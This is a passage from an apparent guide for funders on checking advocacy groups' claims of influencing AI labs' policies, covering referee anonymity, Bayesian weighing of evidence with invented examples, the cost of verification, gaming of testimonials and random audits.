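- Named: the funder may publish the referee's name and words.
- By role: the funder may quote "a member of the policy team".
- Assessment only: the testimony can affect the funder's judgement, but the funder won't publish its contents.
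- Lead only: the funder may use it to look for other evidence and otherwise ignores it.

The funder can promise not to share names or notes with the lab or the grantee, and can label the notes with codes and store the list of names elsewhere. It can also show referees any passage based on their testimony before publishing it. But it can't guarantee that a court will never demand the notes. It also can't release referees from a duty to their employer, so the interviewer should make clear that they are free to decline any question.

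Lab employees are hard to keep anonymous because the field is so small. Buffardi and colleagues found that when only a few people could have given a detailed account, evaluators struggle to disguise them and to confirm what they said independently. Suppose three of the twelve people who took part in Lab A's decision have since left, and one of those three was a lawyer. The description "a former lawyer at the lab who took part in the decision" then identifies one person. Details that seem harmless separately can identify someone when combined, so the funder should count how many people fit the whole description before publishing it.

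Buffardi and colleagues noticed that the same people often move between advocacy groups, governments and funders, and advise evaluators to mention this in their reports. Readers need to know if a referee used to work for the Institute. If saying so would identify the referee, the funder can state only how many of its referees had such ties.

If the funder can't quote testimony, it should still summarise it in its report, with the referee's agreement. For Lab A, the summary might read: "Two people who took part in the decision, one of whom the Institute did not suggest, date the leadership's approval to June. One showed the funder a slide from May that cites the Institute's report. A third participant does not remember the report." Readers can then see how many witnesses there were, how the funder found them, what they could know and where they disagreed. For testimony at the third level,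 the funder can state only that it exists and whether the conclusion depends on it. Somebody who didn't do the interviews, ideally from outside the funder, should then check the summary against the notes.

The grantee should also have a chance to answer unfavourable testimony, which it can do without knowing who gave it. If the funder tells the Institute that a participant dates the decision to February, before the report reached Lab A, the Institute may be able to produce a January email in which it made the same proposal.

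## Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict

A funder checking an influence claim will rarely find that all the evidence agrees. Suppose the funder wants to know whether a report by the Harbour Institute, an invented organisation, contributed to Lab A's decision to accept outside review of its risk reports. Lab A's policy contains the Institute's unusual rule for choosing reviewers, and a friendly referee at the lab says the report helped. But the Institute can't find the written reply to the report that it says the lab's head of safety policy sent.

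One way to combine the evidence is to start with a probability that the claim is true, turn it into odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false) and multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. The funder might start at 30%, because the Institute chose which claim to present and Lab A had other reasons to act. That gives odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. All the numbers here are invented.

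| Evidence | If true | If false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 30% |
| Lab A's policy has the Institute's rule for choosing reviewers | 40% | 10% | 4 | 63% |
| A friendly referee says the report helped | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 72% |
| The Institute can't find the lab's written reply | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 56% |
| A lab slide from May, before the decision, cites the report | 40% | 5% | 8 | 91% |

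Without the slide, the odds are 0.43 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.29, or a probability of 1.29 ÷ 2.29 ≈ 56%. The slide raises the probability to 91%, shifting the odds more than the other three pieces of evidence combined.

The starting point is the least certain number. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, suggests giving every explanation an equal chance, asking a group of people for estimates, or trying several starting points to see how much they matter. A sceptic who started at 10% would reach 25% without the slide and 73% with it, while an admirer who started at 50% would reach 75% and 96%. The slide shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 23. Strong evidence makes the starting point matter less, but most funders will have to decide without evidence as strong as the slide.

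### Three referees with one source

Ratios can be multiplied only if each one measures what a piece of evidence adds to the evidence already counted. Suppose the funder's only evidence is three referees who all say the report helped. If each referee's statement has a ratio of 1.5, multiplying the ratios raises the funder's belief from 30% to 59%.

But suppose all three heard the story from the head of safety policy. Once one of them has said yes, each of the others will almost certainly say yes too, perhaps 97% of the time if the claim is true and 88% if it is false. The second and third referees then have ratios of only 1.1 each, and belief reaches 44%. If they just repeated what the first had said, they would add nothing and belief would stay at 39%. A funder who counts the three as independent will think the claim more likely true than not, even though all three answers rest on one person's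 account.

Referees with separate jobs and no contact with one another can still share a source, for instance if they all read the Institute's announcement of its success. The simplest way to find out is to ask each referee how they know.

Documents can depend on each other too. If the May slide copied the Institute's rule for choosing reviewers and the policy's drafter worked from the slide, the slide and the text match are partly the same evidence. Cutting the slide's ratio from 8 to 4 to allow for this would lower the result from 91% to 84%. Bennett points out that each further piece of the same kind of evidence is less likely to surprise anyone, so at some stage it's better to look for a different kind. For example, a first conversation with the lawyer who opposed outside review would be worth much more than a fourth friendly referee.

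### Numbers or words

The best reason to write the ratios down, especially when two people reach different numbers, is that they can see where they disagree. Suppose the Institute's director puts the probability of the claim at 90%. The funder compares the two calculations and sees that they agree about the text match and the referee. But the director started at 60%, and gave the missing reply a ratio of 1 because the Institute changed email providers that spring and lost some messages. They may never agree on the starting point, but the funder can easily check when the Institute changed providers.

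Bennett also points out that evidence can fit a claim and still make it less likely, if it fits a rival explanation better. Suppose Lab A publicly thanked the Institute. A lab that took the Institute's advice might do this 30% of the time, while one that had already decided and wanted to look as if it had consulted people might do it 40% of the time. The thanks would have a likelihood ratio of 0.75 and should slightly lower the funder's belief in the claim.

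The argument against giving a figure of 56% is that it looks like a measurement but is calculated from guesses. The factor could reasonably be anywhere from 2 to 6 for the text match, 1.2 to 2 for the referee, and 0.3 to 0.8 for the missing reply. Taking the lowest value of each gives 24%, and taking the highest gives 80%, even with the starting estimate unchanged.

People also disagree about much simpler judgements. *Influencing Policy and Civic Space* (Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 24 evaluations of influencing projects by the British aid charity Oxfam GB. Two of the researchers independently coded each project's outcomes and strategies from the same reports. With the codes reduced to yes or no, they agreed 61.4% of the time before resolving their differences by discussion. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. If careful readers differ this much about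 whether a project achieved something or used a given strategy, a funder shouldn't expect to estimate a likelihood ratio to the nearest tenth.

Bennett accepts much of this. The method requires a list of explanations that don't overlap and leave nothing out, and nobody can be certain of having such a list. Applying the method to every piece of evidence also makes an evaluation tedious to write and read. He recommends it only for the few most important pieces, and concludes that formal weighing "holds promise, but not yet proof" of improving evaluations.

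Evaluators can also grade their confidence in words instead of numbers. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, proposes a compromise in which evaluators choose phrases such as "highly confident" or "barely more confident than not", and a specialist converts these into probability ranges and does the updating. She warns that the method takes a while to learn and that few evaluators know it, but expects it to need no more resources than an ordinary case study. She became convinced that evaluators needed Bayes' formula partly because people at her workshops kept confusing hoop tests with smoking guns.

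Oxfam's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for evaluating campaigns, uses no probabilities. The evaluator judges whether a campaign made a crucial contribution, an important one, some contribution or none, and combines this with how fully the outcome materialised. The scale is easy to use, but it mixes two judgements, so a campaign that was crucial to a partial success gets the same rating as one that was important to a complete success. It also has no separate grade for how sure the evaluator is, so readers can't tell whether a rating of "some" was confident or hesitant.

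A sensible compromise is to do the arithmetic privately for the three or four most important pieces of evidence, and to publish the result as a phrase with a range. Without the slide, the evidence for the Institute's claim might support only "slightly more likely than not, between a quarter and four-fifths".

### Months gained

Even a confident verdict that the report contributed does not show what Lab A would have done without it. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, describe their approach as a shift from assessing impact to assessing confidence about impact. The 56% is a measure of confidence, so it would be the same whether the report had brought outside review forward by a week or by ten years.

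A funder choosing between two applicants still needs to make the usual comparison, at least roughly, with what would have happened without each one's work. This is true although Befani (2016) argues in *Clearing the fog* that such a comparison can't capture everything that goes into a policy change, and that evaluators should instead establish whether a clearly defined process took place.

Time is a convenient unit because labs under pressure from laws, rivals and their own staff often do eventually what an organisation asked them to do early. Lab A announced outside review in September. Suppose a law would have forced it to do so the following June. If the report contributed, it gained about nine months, and the expected gain is

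0.56 × 9 months ≈ 5 months

The nine-month figure can itself be an average. Perhaps, if the report contributed, there is a 50% chance that Lab A would have acted in September anyway and a 50% chance that it would have waited eighteen months, because the law might have been late. The expected gain is still five months, but the probability that Lab A would have acted later without the report is only 28%, half the 56% probability that the Institute contributed. An organisation that reports 56% for both probabilities doubles its apparent effect.

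The months gained also can't be added together across organisations. If Lab A needed both the Institute's report and another nonprofit's briefing to its lawyers to act when it did, each organisation can truthfully say that it gained nine months, but donors who funded both got nine months in total. The gain lasts only as long as the policy does. If Lab A drops outside review after four months, the Institute gained at most four months.

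To estimate how much risk the Institute reduced, the funder would also need to know how dangerous Lab A's models were during those months, whether reviewers would find the dangers, and whether the lab would act on what they found. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a month, and outside review prevents between 1% and 20% of accidents. Five months of review then lowers the chance of a serious accident by between 0.00005 and 0.1 percentage points, and the high estimate is 2,000 times the low one. Finding the slide, which raises belief from 56% to 91%, multiplies the estimate by only 1.6.

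Getting a lab to adopt a policy sooner could even do harm, because a weak form of outside review might satisfy regulators who would otherwise have demanded a strong one. A funder can reasonably use months gained to compare organisations that want similar things from labs, but not to compare the Institute with a group working on something else.

### How much checking a grant deserves

A check is worth making only if some possible result would change what the funder does. Suppose nobody has found the May slide yet. Using the table's numbers, the funder has about a 25% chance of finding it. Finding it would raise the funder's belief in the claim from 56% to 91%, and not finding it would lower that belief to 45%. If the funder's threshold for renewing the grant is 40%, the search can't affect the decision. If the threshold is 50%, there is a 75% chance that the search will reverse the decision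 to renew.

This also gives a rough limit on cost. Suppose the grant is £300,000 and, for simplicity, its value is proportional to the funder's confidence in the claim. At 45% confidence, the grant is worth about a tenth less than one that just meets the 50% bar. Moving the money would then gain about £30,000 of value, and a 75% chance of that gain is worth roughly £22,500.

| Level | What the funder does | What it can change |
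|---|---|---|
| One hour | Checks that the report reached the lab before the decision; compares the policy before and after; asks for the full list of recommendations | Whether the claim counts in the grant's favour at all, and whether to look further |
| One week | Builds a timeline; compares other labs' policies; talks to three people, including one whom the grantee didn't suggest; writes down the main ratios | The size, length or renewal of one grant |
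| Outside evaluation | Pays someone independent to examine several claims over some months | Long-term support for an organisation, or for a whole type of work |

An hour of checking is enough to reject a claim but almost never enough to confirm one. A check this short suits small grants and grants the funder would make regardless of what happened at Lab A.

Oxfam's experience gives some idea of what an outside evaluation costs. Its reviews cost about £10,000 each, excluding staff time, according to *When we (rigorously) measure effectiveness, what do we find?* (Hughes, 2012). *Measuring the difficult stuff (empowerment, resilience) and learning from the results* (Green, 2014) gives a range of £15,000 to £40,000, including staff time. These figures are more than a decade old and cover development projects as well as campaigns. A £40,000 evaluation would use 13% of a £300,000 grant but only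 2% of a £2 million one.

Spending more on checking a claim doesn't guarantee a better answer. Hughes said that Oxfam was struggling to get researchers to apply its process-tracing protocol consistently, and attributed this to limited time, budgets and access to data. Access to data would be worse at a lab. Checking also takes lab employees' time, which doesn't appear in the funder's budget. If five funders each call the same dozen people about the same policy, those people will stop answering, so funders should share what they learn where confidentiality allows.

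Bennett would demand more evidence when a wrong verdict would do more harm and when a claim is astonishing. For example, "we helped improve a definition" needs less support than "we persuaded the company to delay its flagship model".

### Judging the organisation instead of the win

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt think most of the effort spent checking claims of influence is misdirected. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), they argued that funders should evaluate advocates rather than individual acts of advocacy.

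Teles and Schmitt's main reason is luck. US campaigners for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions both spent years and a lot of money, built broad coalitions and won over some businesses. In 2010 Congress passed the health care law, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly chance. An evaluator who studied only the two results would have drawn unfounded lessons about strategy.

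They recommend that funders spread their money over many bets, judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, and ask whether an organisation can adapt when circumstances change. Its reputation in the field also matters, though rivals may judge it too harshly and friends too kindly. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who has spent years learning which sources to trust. They also warn against formal procedures that offer only "the appearance of objective criteria", as a careless Bayesian calculation does.

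Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, evaluators at the Walton Family Foundation, disagreed with Teles and Schmitt, replying in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders can judge advocacy by evidence that others can verify. Teles and Schmitt had named the foundation as a model of their approach. Walton asks each grantee to agree in advance on measures that specify who will achieve what, how much will change, by when, and how anyone will know. Grantees can amend the measures midway.

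Their example is a report on teacher evaluation by the New Teacher Project, which Walton helped fund. Arne Duncan, the US education secretary, cited it in a speech soon after it was published in 2009. They call this clear and objective evidence of impact. For a later report, they counted media coverage and downloads.

The example doesn't support as much as they claim. Duncan's speech is good evidence that the report reached him and that he found it useful, but it doesn't show that he changed any policy because of it. Downloads are even weaker evidence. Teles dismissed them, along with page impressions, as "vanity metrics" in a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. But agreeing on the measures beforehand stops an organisation from choosing afterwards which results to count as successes, and Teles and Schmitt offer no equally good way to prevent this.

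Evaluators Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer also objected, in responses published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that the essay hadn't cited a decade of work on evaluating advocacy. Teles and Schmitt answered that one planning tool offered 43 activities and outcomes from which evaluators could build whatever model they liked, so anyone who used it was exercising judgement and should admit it.

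Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose a good organisation succeeds in 30% of its attempts to influence labs and a mediocre one in 15%. A single success has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 2 in favour of the organisation being good. Three successes in ten attempts have a ratio of

(0.30 ÷ 0.15)³ × (0.70 ÷ 0.85)⁷ ≈ 2.1

which is hardly better. Twelve successes in forty attempts have a ratio of about 18. Teles and Schmitt are therefore right that one win says little about skill and that a long record says much more. But the record has to be very long, and most AI safety organisations are young and deal with only a handful of labs.

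If nobody checks whether the twelve successes were real, or counts the twenty-eight failures, the organisation's reputation rests on unverified claims. Funders should base their decisions on the organisation, as Teles and Schmitt recommend, and check a few of its claims thoroughly to learn how far to trust the rest.

### What grantees do once testimonials pay

If a funder starts to reward praise from lab employees, organisations will notice. They will ask friendly contacts for quotations, stay in touch with people the funder might ask, and spend more time on labs whose staff like to talk. None of this is dishonest, but it makes testimony less informative. If cultivated referees would confirm a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 85% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.1.

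Text matches can also be gamed. An organisation can fill its recommendations with odd phrases, hoping that one ends up in a policy, or recommend changes that it knows are coming. Bennett suggests choosing measures that people can satisfy only by doing the work, but admits that such measures are hard to devise.

Organisations that criticise labs would be harmed most. If grants depend on favourable testimony from Anthropic or OpenAI, staff at those companies gain some power over which of their critics survive. A nonprofit might soften a report to protect its references, even if nobody at the lab asked it to. Funders should therefore never make favourable testimony a condition of a grant. They should also accept a hostile lab employee's complaint about pressure as evidence, but treat it with caution.

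Random selection limits much of this, because an organisation that doesn't know which claim the funder will check has to be careful with all of them. Suppose the Institute lists twelve claims a year, four of them inflated, and the funder picks two at random. The chance of picking at least one inflated claim is

1 − (8/12 × 7/11) ≈ 58%

and over two years it is about 82%. The check also has to be good enough to recognise an inflated claim. Since the Institute could pad its list with trivial but true claims, the funder should give more weight in the draw to the claims on which the grant application relies most.

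Oxfam GB did something like this with its own work for a decade. In the first round it picked 26 of 362 mature projects, 9 of which were attempts to influence policy, according to Giving What We Can's *Does Oxfam help*. Outside evaluators assessed the campaigns and Oxfam published the results, according to Coffman. Hughes wrote that Oxfam chose projects at random to avoid cherry-picking, but that this perhaps caused the most controversy inside the organisation, partly because some of the projects were small and of little strategic importance.

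Shephard and colleagues found 15 attempts to change policy in the evaluations and classed 8 of them (53%) as successes. Only 3 of the 8 were full successes on their scale. The failures included a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana, apparently the same one that Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) used in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* to demonstrate their method of weighing evidence.

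A funder of AI safety work could get a similar figure for influence claims, which would be a much better starting point than a guess. If the funder investigated 20 randomly chosen claims and 6 proved true, it could start with a 30% probability that the next claim is true, though with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. The funder couldn't use Oxfam's 53% instead, because that figure covers projects in other fields and measures whether they succeeded, not whether Oxfam's claims about them were true.

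Oxfam has since given up random selection. In *What worked, what didn't*, Katrina Barnes explains that Oxfam will concentrate on innovative or strategically important work and give its partners more say over what evaluators ask. Shephard and colleagues had also recommended choosing more projects deliberately, although they acknowledged that random samples gave an unbiased picture. Deliberate selection makes sense for learning which strategies work, but it is a poor way to check whether organisations are telling the truth, particularly if they help to choose the questions.

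Random checks work better if organisations also report failed attempts, which the forty-attempt calculation above requires. But organisations won't volunteer their failures to a funder who punishes them for it, and they may doubt a promise not to. The funder could make the promise more credible by publishing, with the grantee's permission, an example of a grant it renewed after the grantee honestly reported a failure. It could also spend longer checking organisations that list no failures.

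The last safeguard is a right of reply, which should cover the whole verdict and not just unfavourable testimony. Before settling on a verdict, the funder shows the Institute its reasoning, with any confidential testimony removed, and gives it perhaps two weeks to respond. If the Institute finds the lab's missing reply, the ratio of 0.5 no longer applies and belief rises from 56% to at least 72%. If the Institute only says the verdict is unfair, the funder keeps the number and publishes the objection beside it. Lab A should have the same chance to correct facts about its own decisions, but neither organisation should be able to veto the verdict.
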